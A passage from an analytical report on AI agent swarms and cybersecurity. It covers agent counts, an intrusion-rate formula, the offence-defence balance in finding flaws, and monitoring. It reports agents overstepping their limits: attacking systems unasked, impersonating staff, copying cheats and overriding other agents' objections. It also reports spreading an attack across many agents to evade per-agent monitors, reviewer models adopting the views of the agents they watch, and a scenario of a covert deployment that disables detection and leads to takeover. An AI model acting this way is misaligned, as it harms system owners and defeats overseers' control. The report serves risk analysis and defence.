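Large groups of agents also get in each other's way. The agents on the Hugging Face message board invented rules for sharing their tools, such as writing "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to object. These rules sometimes worked, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents ignored them in other cases. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that someone had overwritten its files despite its request to leave them alone.

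On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action nobody had intended. At least 19 agents then began signing messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it. An attacker who plans a swarm in advance could avoid some of this confusion, so the mistakes of an improvised group are only limited reassurance.

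Noise is a more dependable weakness, because thousands of agents scanning machines and trying credentials produce far more traffic than one careful intruder. OpenAI's agents set off the alarms in June and July by scanning, overloading the package service and using accounts in unusual ways. The first two alarms did not stop the agents, so noise helps defenders only when somebody understands the alarm and acts on it.

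The experimental worm was also easy to spot in principle, because it left the same kinds of traces across machines. Guan and colleagues warn that a real attacker could tell the agents to hide these traces. An attacker can also make a swarm harder to detect by having it send less traffic, but it would then usually spread more slowly, which gives owners more time to patch.

Defenders can use many copies too. OpenAI recommends that organisations have their own agents constantly try to break their protections, to find new gaps before attackers do. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses. Agents that repair weaknesses would leave fewer machines for a worm to enter, and agents that detect and clean infections would raise γ in the epidemic equation. An agent that recognises an attack can also tell all the others what to look for.

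Vaid's experiments suggest that warnings between agents can reduce cheating if they come early. When one teammate had cheated and the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat. One warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In the networks of 256 agents, warnings kept the share of cheaters at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

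Guards that run on the same model as the agents they watch, or on a closely related one, may share their blind spots. Wijk and colleagues had this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, some of which came from agents running on Sol. The reviewer often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing without questioning it. More copies of the same reviewer might not have helped, since the same argument might have persuaded them all.

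## How many agents are expected and how many incidents that implies

Estimates of how many agents are running now differ widely, mainly because sources count different things. TechNode's *China's active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) gives an estimate of 79.4 million active agents worldwide, but does not define "active". Microsoft's customers had registered 50 million agents by November. If both figures measured the same thing, Microsoft's customers would have almost two thirds of the world's agents, which seems unlikely.

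### How many agents are running now

Business surveys usually count each agent a company has set up for a job. Scout OS's *12 Agents, and Half of Them Don't Talk to Each Other* describes a Salesforce survey of 1,050 IT leaders, whose companies ran 12 agents on average. One such agent may run as hundreds of copies, as in Microsoft's registry, and Li and Bye would count each copy separately.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, but that their use of agents "remains early". Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that, at organisations outside OpenAI, the share of active ChatGPT or Codex users who used Codex, the agent product, rose from just above 0% in August 2025 to about 17% by June 2026. At OpenAI, where staff face few limits on cost or access, Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens, so use elsewhere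 could still grow a great deal.

Tokens measure how much agents do, regardless of how many agents there are. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and humans used 1.4 trillion, according to *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026). But most of the agents' tokens are text the model has already processed, because the agent's program resends the history of the task at each step. The fivefold difference therefore overstates how much new work agents do.

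Security also depends on what agents can do, because an agent that can only read files has few ways to break into anything. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the number of publicly released tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol grew from about 5,000 to 177,000 in a year. Tools that act on other systems, for example by running code, rose from 24% of monthly downloads to 65%.

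### How much web traffic agents cause

Bots overtook people in requests for web pages in 2026, but most of these bots are not agents. PPC Land reports that bots made 57.4% of the requests Cloudflare measured in the week to 5 June. In March, Cloudflare's chief executive had predicted that bots would not overtake people until the end of 2027 (Fortune, 2026).

The figure for "agent traffic" in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare blog post by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, covers all non-human traffic, including search eng
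crawlers, which have copied web pages for decades. Among requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, 52% were to collect AI training data. Training crawlers copy pages in bulk and make no decisions about how to reach a goal.

HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) uses a narrower definition of agents: autonomous systems that move through websites, fill in forms and make purchases. Traffic from these agents grew almost eightyfold in a year but was still only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025. About 5% of the agent traffic went to login pages and 2.3% to checkout pages. The figures cover only HUMAN Security's customers, and agents have spread since then, so their share of all web traffic in late 2026 is unknown.

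Even an exact figure for agents' share of web traffic would not give the number of agents. Sandi Besen of IBM Research points out that one question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. But an agent that sorts its owner's email all day may never visit a website.

### Forecasts from plans and forecasts from chips

The IT leaders in the Salesforce survey expected their companies to run 20 agents on average by 2027, up from 12. These plans may change, and the number of agents doesn't show how much work each one does. Longer-term forecasts vary enormously. The report that TechNode describes forecasts 2.2 billion active agents by 2030, about 28 times the 2026 figure. In Axios' *The bot population bomb*, the investor Rohit Krishnan says that serious use of agents would lead to a trillion "very quickly", or about 125 for every person alive.

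The other way to estimate the number of agents is to divide the available computing capacity by what one agent uses. Li and Bye start with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They convert the memory shipments expected from 2025 to 2027 into a number of standard chips, then multiply by the number of sessions one chip can run at once. For example, to use invented numbers, 10 million chips running ten sessions each would support 100 million agents.

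Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the number of agents running at once on leading models at 33 to 171 million. An agent can work all 168 hours of a week and a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent supplies the hours of 4.2 employees. In hours worked, ignoring quality, the range is therefore equivalent to about 140 to 720 million employees.

The choice of model makes an even larger difference. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the same chips could run 30 to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5 or 1.9 billion on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. An older estimate for OpenAI alone also depended heavily on the method. Epoch AI got about 100,000 digital workers when it divided the company's computing power by that of a human brain, some 500 times fewer than it got with its own method.

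These are estimates of how many agents the chips could run, and customers may not want that many. Li and Bye calculate that if AI companies sold only 20% of the capacity at current prices, they would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the companies' revenues keep growing fivefold annually, they will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which at current prices would mean selling only 4 to 8% of the capacity.

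But prices are falling quickly. Stewart reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped by about 47% per quarter for three years. At that rate, it falls to about 8% of its starting level in a year (0.53^4), so the same money buys roughly 13 times as much. Chips are also running agents more efficiently. Inference capacity grew 4.6 times in one year while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. A shortage of customers at today's prices is therefore weak evidence that the number of agents will stay low.

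The best-known earlier forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, a leading company runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer in March 2027. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027, one company could use 6% of its computing resources to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed.

The scenario's forecast of the number of agents looks achievable and may be too low. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a single hacking test in July 2026, and even the low end of Epoch AI's range is more than 150 times the scenario's 200,000, though Epoch AI's range covers every company's chips. The forecast of the agents' ability is more doubtful. None of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own work in November met its standard for employees. A superhuman AI programmer would also have to appear within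 about four months for the scenario to be on time.

### From agents to break-ins

A simple formula turns a number of agents into an expected number of break-ins:

expected intrusions per day = N × k × p × s

N is the number of agents, k is the number of tasks each one does per day, p is the share of tasks in which an agent makes an unauthorised attempt on someone else's system, and s is the share of those attempts that succeed.

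In an invented example, suppose 10 million agents (N) each do 20 tasks a day (k), one task in a million leads to an attempted intrusion (p), and 10% of attempts succeed (s). Each day, the agents do 200 million tasks, make 200 attempts and break into 20 systems. The table shows the intrusions per day for other values of N and p, with k kept at 20 and s at 10%.

| Number of agents | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in 100 million | p = 5 in 10 billion |
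|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 20 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 80 million | 160 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 billion | 2,000 | 20 | 1 |
| 2.2 billion | 4,400 | 44 | 2.2 |

For a billion agents to cause fewer than one intrusion a day, p, the chance of an unauthorised attempt per task, has to be below 5 in 10 billion. An employee who did 20 tasks every day with that error rate would make one unauthorised attempt about every 270,000 years.

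Confusion about what counts as an agent matters less here because the result depends on N × k, the total number of tasks. A registry with many idle entries has a large N and a small k, while a count of running sessions has a smaller N and a larger k. Salesforce counts the tasks that agents on its platform complete, and as of April 2026 that number was growing by 15% a month. At that rate it would grow more than fivefold in a year. If N × k grew that fast across all agents, p × s would have to fall by about 80% a year to keep the number of break-ins level.

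Nobody has a good estimate of p for agents in ordinary use, because we know of cases in which agents attacked systems unasked but not how many tasks those cases came from. The success rate, s, is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents taking another company's test probed the site and impersonated staff but didn't reach any private data. Three failures are compatible with a success rate of 10%, or even 50%, since three attempts would then all fail one time in eight.

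### Why testing can't easily show that agents are safe enough

To show with 95% confidence that p is below 5 in 10 billion, a developer would have to watch its agents do about 6 billion tasks without a single attempt. Suppose p is exactly at the limit. The chance that one task passes without an attempt is 1 − p, and the chance that n tasks all do is (1 − p)^n. For a very small p this is almost the same as e^(−np). The developer wants a test that a model this bad would pass only 5% of the time, so

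e^(−np) = 0.05, which gives np ≈ 3 and n ≈ 3 / (5 × 10^−10) = 6 billion.

A model at the limit would make an average of three attempts in 6 billion tasks, with only a 5% chance of making none. If the developer saw one attempt, it would need about 9.5 billion tasks in total, with no second attempt, to support the same claim.

At a hypothetical price of ten cents a task, the 6 billion tasks would cost $600 million. A billion agents in real use would finish that many in about seven hours. Real use would provide the evidence much faster than a test, but any attempts would be against real systems.

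The developer also has to recognise each attempt. If its monitor misses half of them, the test needs twice as many tasks. False alarms are a bigger nuisance. A monitor that wrongly flags one task in a million would raise 6,000 false alarms over the whole test, and people would have to check them all to be sure none was real.

Testers can save a lot of work if they know which tasks are dangerous. The agents described earlier mostly started probing when they could not finish a task. Suppose that 1% of tasks are impossible and that agents never make an attempt during the others. The limit for impossible tasks is then 5 in 100 million, and testers need only 60 million of these tasks to check it. The saving depends on agents making no attempts during the other 99% of tasks, and checking that would take billions of tasks. The agents must also be unable to tell that they are being tested, or they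 may behave better than they would at work.

### Where the formula misleads

The formula counts a break-in at a statistics website the same as one at a company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 intrusions cost $1,000 each and the other costs $1 billion. The average is about $1 million, but a year of records might not include the expensive one, and people who looked only at those records would greatly underestimate the danger.

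A single value of p also hides large differences between tasks and models. In a hacking test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate of attacks more than a hundredfold. A value of p measured for one product may therefore be badly wrong for another that runs on the same model. A new model can have a different p, so a developer that relied on 6 billion test tasks would have to rerun them for each release. Better models may also raise s. If agents make the same number of attempts but succeed in 50% of them instead of 10%, break-ins increase fivefold.

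The formula also gives only an average, but failures cluster when agents share methods or run on the same model. Even 6 billion test tasks might not reveal this clustering if each agent worked alone.

Human attackers don't fit the formula well either. When a criminal directs an agent to attack a network, almost every task is an attempt, so p is close to 1. A thousand such agents doing 20 tasks a day would make 20,000 attempts, 100 times as many as the 10 million honest agents make in the first example. Hijacking can also raise p for honest agents, by an amount that depends on how many traps attackers set.

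### Whether incidents are already increasing

Counts of actual incidents mostly show an increase. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of attacks in which someone used AI or probably did. It lists 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI reportedly carried out part of the attack itself in 79 of the 177, compared with 13 of the 80 in 2025. Because the list includes only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote about, growing interest in the subject could explain some of the rise. Each entry is an operation, which can have hundreds of victims.

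Other records cover all cyber incidents, whether or not AI was involved. British organisations reported 1,371 between July and September, about 15 a day and more than in any earlier quarter (Martin, 2026, *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*). Reuters' *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows* (2026) reports that clients of the insurance broker Marsh had 105 incidents in late October, compared with 48 in May. According to Kobie's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (2026), some firms are too busy to take on new clients, though not everyone in the industry agrees that security companies are struggling to keep up.

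Attacks on organisations are probably increasing, although polls of US adults seem to contradict this. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* found no detectable increase between June and September. But the polls ended before October, when Marsh's figure was high, and they can miss break-ins at organisations. The effects on ordinary people have probably been too small or too indirect so far for a poll to pick up.

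These records can't provide a value for p, because none of them separates agents that acted unasked from agents that criminals directed, and most don't separate AI from other causes. They do give a sense of scale. Twenty extra intrusions a day would more than double the number British organisations now report to the regulator, but would be hard to notice if spread around the world.

### Forecasts of very large attacks

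The worst attacks take far more work than a typical break-in, but we can estimate how many agents could do that work. In the SolarWinds operation of 2019 and 2020, hackers working for the Russian state hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network program and got into several US government departments. Technology executives told the Senate that at least 1,000 engineers must have taken part, though some of their companies had been victims, so they had a reason to exaggerate. If 200 people each worked eight 40-hour weeks, the operation took 64,000 hours. A low estimate for an attack on such a target might be 10,000 hours.

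Let W be the hours of skilled human work, N the number of agents, V their speed compared with a person, and F the share of their actions that they spend on the attack. The time they need is

T = W / (N × V × F).

If an attack takes 10,000 hours of human work, a hundred agents that work five times as fast as people and spend only 1% of their actions on it to stay hidden would need 10,000 / (100 × 5 × 0.01) = 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. With 10,000 agents, each could spend just one action in 10,000 on the attack and the group would still finish in 12 weeks. A larger group can therefore hide the same attack much better from a monitor that checks one agent at a time, because each agent does almost nothing unusual.

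As a rough comparison, the main advance of the Hugging Face attack took at most about 9,100 agent-hours, since about 700 agents took part and it lasted less than 13 hours. That is close to the low estimate for a major operation, but these agents made little effort to hide from people, and many of them spent nearly all their time on the attack. The formula also assumes that work divides perfectly among agents, which it did not at Hugging Face. Some steps can't be split up. For example, the SolarWinds hackers had to wait for customers to install an update, and more hackers would not have shortened the wait.

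Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, warned in August 2026 that within six months the best agents would probably be capable of setting up a covert deployment inside an AI company, with copies that keep running on the company's chips without its staff knowing. Cotra thinks another jump in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness as large as July's could give agents a strong motive to keep such a deployment going, and that their abilities are improving fast enough to make it possible.

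Cotra then describes how this could grow into a takeover. The hidden agents would weaken the systems meant to detect them and bring newer, more capable models into the group. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents would gradually gain control of the company and its next models. If governments and armies depended on those models by then, the agents might be able to seize power outside the company too.

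The later steps are much more speculative than the first, because each requires the company to keep missing what is going on. But the steps are not independent, since agents that had disabled the monitoring would find every later step easier. Multiplying separate probabilities for each step would therefore understate the likelihood of the outcome.

Cotra's estimate for the first step extrapolates from a single incident, in which OpenAI had left basic protections off. It also forecasts what agents will be able to do, so it could be right even if no covert deployment exists when the six months end in February 2027. A successful one would also be hard to find, so the lack of a reported case by then would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

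## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can use agents too, so cheaper attacks won't necessarily make the internet more dangerous. Specialists discuss which side gains more in terms of the offence-defence balance, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines as how much each side has to invest, relative to the other, to win. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the two sides need many of the same skills. Both search for flaws and break into networks, though defenders do so to test them. An agent that gets better at these tasks therefore helps both sides. But once a flaw is found, an attacker needs only a working exploit, while defenders have to write a fix and install it on every machine.

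### Does finding flaws make software safer?

Most people in security assume it is better for a researcher to find a flaw than for an attacker to find it. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, questioned whether this justifies the effort of looking for flaws. Publishing a flaw with its fix helps attackers, as described earlier, and attackers might never have found the flaw if researchers had said nothing.

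Let C_pub be the cost of the break-ins that follow publication, C_priv the cost of break-ins while only attackers know about the flaw, and p the chance that attackers would find it themselves. Publishing costs C_pub, and silence costs p(C_priv + C_pub) on average. Publishing therefore reduces the harm only if

p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

Suppose publishing a flaw leads to 100 break-ins, and attackers who found it first would cause another 25 before anyone noticed. Publishing then helps only if p, the chance that attackers would otherwise find the flaw, is above 100/125, or 80%.

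Whether p is anywhere near that high depends on how many flaws the software contains. If there are very many, two people will rarely find the same one, and fixing a few hardly reduces the supply. Rescorla searched a public database of flaws from 1997 to 2002 for evidence that the supply was running out and found very little. In the best case for defenders, it took about 2.5 years to find half of the flaws. The data were also consistent with no depletion at all.

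The database often had poor records of when a flaw first entered a program. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, avoided this problem by tracing flaws through OpenBSD's source code. People reported 140 flaws over seven and a half years, 87 of which were already in the code at the start of that period. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found, which implies that about 40 remained. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox and concluded that both had become more secure.

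These studies counted reports but could not measure the effort behind them, so reports may have fallen because people lost interest or because the remaining flaws were too hard for them to find. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found was in the code for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied. Firefox had also been getting safer for years when Mozilla fixed 271 more security bugs in a single release. The number of flaws that people could find with the methods of the time probably did fall, but a better method uncovered many more.

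### How often two parties find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure the overlap directly. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) used a private group's records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. Outsiders had found and disclosed less than 1% of the flaws in a given stockpile within 90 days, about 5.7% within a year, and 40% over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public.

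Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two people reported the same flaw to the makers of Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Across more than 2,600 flaws, the rate was 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. They first published higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, but lowered them after finding that some duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting twice.

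The overlap may be larger in the second study because people who report flaws for a reward tend to search the same products in similar ways. Makers of secret exploits look for different kinds of flaws with different methods. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also notes that Ablon and Bogart measured how often flaws became public, not how often a second group found them and kept quiet.

At either rate, Rescorla's condition is hard to meet. If p is 12.7%, publishing helps only if secret attacks would do almost seven times as much harm as the public ones. If p is 40%, the rate over 14 years, they would still have to do one and a half times as much. But people did nearly all of this searching by hand, and agents could make p much higher.

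### What happens when both sides search more

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance between attackers and defenders changes as both invest more. In its simple models of ground invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

A small model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose attackers find a share a of all the flaws in a program, and defenders independently find and fix a share d. Defenders miss a share 1 − d of what the attackers have found, so the attackers are left with

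a(1 − d).

The table assumes that attackers and defenders find the same share of flaws (a = d). Its last column gives the chance, 1 − [1 − a(1 − d)]^20, that a program that started with 20 flaws has at least one that attackers have found but defenders have not.

| Share each side finds | Flaws only attackers have | Chance of at least one among 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75% | 62% |
| 50% | 25% | 99.7% |
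| 90% | 9% | 85% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% |

When each side finds 5% of the flaws, they rarely find the same one, so nearly all the flaws attackers find stay unfixed. If both sides search more, attackers find new flaws much faster than defenders fix the ones attackers already have. The share of all flaws that attackers have found and defenders haven't fixed peaks at 25%, when each side finds half. It falls after that because defenders have already fixed most of what attackers find.

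Defenders need to get well past this peak, because a single good flaw can be enough for a break-in. At 90%, attackers have far fewer secret flaws than at 50%, but are still more likely to have at least one than at 5%. A well-defended program such as Firefox improves the defenders' odds by forcing attackers to combine several flaws.

One side may be better at searching than the other. If defenders always find twice as many flaws as attackers, the share that only attackers find peaks at 12.5%, when attackers find a quarter of the flaws and defenders find half. A software maker has the source code and can search it before release, so this kind of advantage is realistic for a company like Google, but less so for a volunteer who maintains a library alone.

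### Adding the machines that don't get the fix

So far the model has assumed that every fix reaches every machine. Suppose instead that the owner of a machine installs a share u of the fixes, and that attackers learn about every published flaw. They can then use their secret flaws and also the published ones that the owner has not fixed. The usable share is

a(1 − d) + d(1 − u).

| Share each side finds | No fixes installed | 50% installed | 90% installed | 99% installed |
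|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.75% | 7.25% | 5.25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 30% | 25.5% |
| 90% | 99% | 54% | 18% | 9.9% |

When both sides find 90% of the flaws, attackers can use about 10% of them on a machine that gets nearly every fix, and 54% on one that gets half. If both sides found everything, attackers would have no flaws known only to them, and the usable share would be 1 − u. That would be 1% for the careful owner and 50% for the one who installs half the fixes, up from 7.25% at the start. A legacy system that can't take any fixes would be open to every flaw in its software. Better searching can therefore make a browser much safer while making an old hospital machine much less safe.

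The same formula also helps to settle the old argument about publishing flaws. It can be rewritten as

a + d(1 − u − a).

When defenders find more flaws, d goes up, which lowers the usable share only if a is larger than 1 − u. An owner therefore benefits from the defenders' search only if attackers are more likely to find a flaw on their own than the owner is to miss the fix. If attackers find 5% of flaws, the search helps only owners who install more than 95% of fixes, but if attackers find half, it helps everyone who installs more than half of the fixes.

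So Rescorla may have been right to worry in 2005, when attackers found few flaws by themselves and owners patched slowly. Agents that search for flaws on attackers' behalf weaken his argument, because flaws that defenders leave alone are less likely to stay hidden. He expected automatic patching to strengthen the case for publishing flaws and faster exploit-writing by attackers to weaken it, and both changes have since happened.

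### When both sides use the same model

The assumption that attackers and defenders search independently is the one most likely to be wrong. A critic questioned it in 2004, telling Rescorla that, in his own experience, others were often likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that the question was open.

If attackers and defenders run the same AI model on the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws. Chauvin expects this overlap and considers it good for defence. The many duplicates in Anthropic's ledger offer some support for that expectation. Suppose attackers find half of all flaws. If defenders independently find and fix half, attackers are left with 25% of all flaws. If the overlap is greater and defenders have fixed 90% of the flaws attackers find, attackers are left with only 5%.

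Attackers have good reason to avoid such overlap. Chauvin notes that they already concentrate on code they know nobody has fuzzed, and they could direct agents the same way. If this lowered c to 20%, they would keep 40%. The overlap is probably largest in programs like Firefox, which many people scan with the best models, and smallest in software like the town library's catalogue, which perhaps no defender has scanned.

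Using the same model also doesn't help defenders who are slow to fix the flaws it finds. Suppose each side finds half of the flaws, but only 12% of those the defenders find have a fix, as with Anthropic's reports in early November. Then defenders fix only 6% of all flaws (d = 6%), and attackers can still use 47% instead of 25%. The share with a fix should rise, but open-weight models are improving too.

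In another respect the model is too pessimistic, because attackers don't use every published flaw. With 90% of flaws found and half the fixes installed, published but unfixed flaws make up 45% of the total. If attackers exploited only 1.4% of these, the rate for published flaws in general, exploited flaws would make up about 0.6% of the total. The true danger lies between these figures, because attackers choose the most useful flaws and could exploit more if they needed to.

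### Who has gained more so far

Joshua Saxe told ChinaTalk that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers. Saxe said defenders had used it to fix tens of thousands of flaws, while attackers still relied mostly on known bugs and on tricking people. Saxe thought the US government should have let Anthropic and OpenAI release their strongest models sooner, because defenders were making good use of them.

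Saxe has two good reasons for this view. Software makers can run every available tool on their code before they release it, so attackers have to look for the flaws that remain. Defenders can also use agents to watch networks. Even the largest cloud companies have only dozens or scores of people following up on suspicious activity, and tens of thousands of agents could check far more of it. This kind of defence can keep up with a very large number of attacks. If defenders add a barrier that stops nine attempts in ten, attackers have to make ten times as many attempts to get the same number through, as long as the new barrier doesn't share a weakness with the existing ones.

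Much of the evidence from 2026 supports Saxe's view. Attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding, and polls of US adults found no increase in cyber incidents up to September. But counts like these overstate defenders' success, because fixes are public while some attacks stay secret. Saxe, who recently co-founded a security company, may also see more of the defenders' successes than most people do.

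Attackers mostly use known flaws, which suggests that they have few secret ones or don't need them. But on a machine without the fix, a known flaw is just as dangerous as a secret one. The PaperCut attacker entered at least 440 servers through flaws that already had a fix. The record number of incidents in Britain and the rise in Marsh's figures also suggest that some organisations are doing worse against attackers even as software makers do better.

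### The next few years

The economist Robin Hanson expects attackers to be ahead for a few years. In *The Coming Hackastrophe* (Overcoming Bias, 2026), he argues that programmers have long known how to write fairly secure software but have been too rushed to do it. Insecure programs survived because breaking into them took skilled people a lot of work. AI removes this protection quickly, but secure replacements will take years, partly because there is little secure software for AI to learn from. Until then, Hanson expects companies to remove features and customers to give up programs they can't trust.

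Hanson's reasoning is strongest for software that nobody can repair, because the model suggests that each published flaw leaves machines running it more exposed. One reader replied that their company was already planning for all its internet-connected computers to be down for months, and was keeping some machines offline in reserve.

There was little sign of a wider retreat by December 2026. Companies were adding millions of agents, and owners of vulnerable PHP servers spent October patching them instead of taking their websites down permanently. The PHP flaws also proved hard to exploit reliably at first, which counts against the idea that most software is cheap to hack. However, the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and GLM-5.3 showed how cheap some attacks have become. Hanson expected the trouble to start within a few years, so one year without it does not refute his prediction.

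His point about training data may be weaker than the rest. Developers can also train a model by testing the code it writes and rewarding it when the tests find no flaws, which doesn't require a large collection of secure programs. But so far AI has been better at finding flaws than at fixing them. Adam Shostack, a security specialist, argues on the Shostack + Friends Blog (2026) that if companies can trust models to develop software, the models should be writing patches that work, and that they aren't.

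Bruce Schneier has become more confident about defenders' prospects in the long term than in the short term. In October 2025, Schneier, Adkins and Evron warned in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI might shift the advantage completely to attackers. They also described how defence could catch up. AI would first help specialists find flaws, then become a routine service for companies, and then repair code before its release. Eventually organisations might fix the software they run without waiting for its maker. They called all of this speculation. In May 2026, Schneier wrote in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that he expected defenders with AI to have the advantage in the end. He still thought the short term would be more dangerous, since finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it.

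### Whether the stock of flaws can run out

In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier is optimistic that AI that finds flaws will help defenders more than attackers. He argues that a patch permanently stops attackers from using a flaw, and that their exploits for it become less useful as owners install the patch.

Chauvin reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He thinks most severe flaws are fairly obvious to anyone who looks for them in the right piece of code, and that they survived because nobody had read that code. Agents can read all the code, and if defenders find every flaw, attackers have no zero-days left. He expects the hardest exceptions to be flaws that depend on timing, use of memory after a program has released it, and weaknesses in the design of cryptographic protocols. He expects a rough transition in 2026 and 2027, mainly because system owners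 install fixes slowly.

He guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier tools found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in the code they searched. If he is right, that code is past the model's peak at 50%, at least once maintainers have fixed those flaws. The best evidence for his guess comes from curl, where Anthropic's reports led to only a few minor confirmed flaws after other AI tools had searched the code.

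The evidence from Firefox points the other way. Mythos Preview and a better search system found many more bugs soon after the search with Opus 4.6. The first search may have left most of the code unread, because Firefox is much larger than curl, or the newer model may have found flaws that the older one could not recognise. A fairer test of Chauvin's estimate would give each new model the same old version of a program and the same budget, then count the severe flaws that all earlier models had missed.

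Older evidence also gives some reason for doubt. *Software Security Economics* (2012) predicted that the rate of security fixes would fall as flaws became harder to find, but found no sign of this in Mozilla's software or in two widely used web server programs, Apache httpd and Tomcat. One possible reason is that programmers keep adding code. Shi and colleagues found that OpenBSD and Firefox improved over time even though newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

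Software never quite runs out of flaws because programmers keep adding new ones. Suppose they add 100 flaws a year and defenders remove 20% of the flaws present each year. The total settles at 500, where defenders remove as many flaws as programmers add. If agents help defenders remove 80% a year, the total settles at 125. But if programmers also use agents to write so much more code that they add 400 flaws a year, it goes back to 500. The long-run outcome therefore depends as much on how carefully companies check new code as on how many old flaws they find.

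New programs have also been harder to attack at first. *Familiarity breeds contempt* (2010) found that attackers and researchers took considerably longer to find the first zero-day in a new release than they then took to find the second, apparently because they had to learn the code first. An agent can read unfamiliar code in minutes, so this protection may be disappearing. Developers can use agents to search a program just as quickly before releasing it, but they have to do so for every release.

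Even if software flaws ran out, attackers could still log in with stolen passwords, trick employees and exploit badly configured machines. Chauvin is optimistic about software flaws, but he thinks agents strongly favour attackers in these live break-ins. He guesses that they might raise the cost of cybercrime for vulnerable people tenfold or more, despite better defences. Saxe's rough guess is that agents could make criminals about three times as productive, as they have done for programmers.

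The two disagree more clearly about what defenders can do. Saxe believes defenders would have the advantage inside networks too if they used AI as well as they could, but admits that they will adopt it slowly and unevenly. A large bank may have hundreds of security staff who can use agents to watch its network. At the other end, Saxe gives the example of a regional hospital group with two IT workers, one of whom has perhaps learned some security.

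## Measures that would make a large agent population safer

A hospital group with two IT workers can do little about how other people's agents behave, but the companies that train those agents can do more, starting with how they reward a model that can't finish its task.

### Teaching agents to stop

Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has more widely used graders that score how an agent worked as well as whether it finished. These graders reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

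Suppose success earns one point, giving up earns nothing, and an agent with an impossible task has a 5% chance of cheating undetected. Cheating then earns 0.05 points on average, so training favours it over giving up. If reporting the problem earns 0.3 points, reporting is better than cheating. But an agent can't always tell an impossible task from a hard one. If every such report earned 0.3 points, the agent would do best to report any task it had less than a 30% chance of solving. The grader therefore has to distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones, which can be difficult, as with the unsolved ExploitGym tasks.

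Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time in Vaid's experiments on copied cheating, so a model can do this at least on short programming tasks. It may be harder to train an agent to do the same after it has been stuck for days. OpenAI is also teaching its models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them, and to keep to their original task when they find an exposed password.

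### Monitoring and isolation

Training can fail, so OpenAI also has AI monitors read its agents' written reasoning and actions. It now requires this whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of an alert, according to its technical report. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

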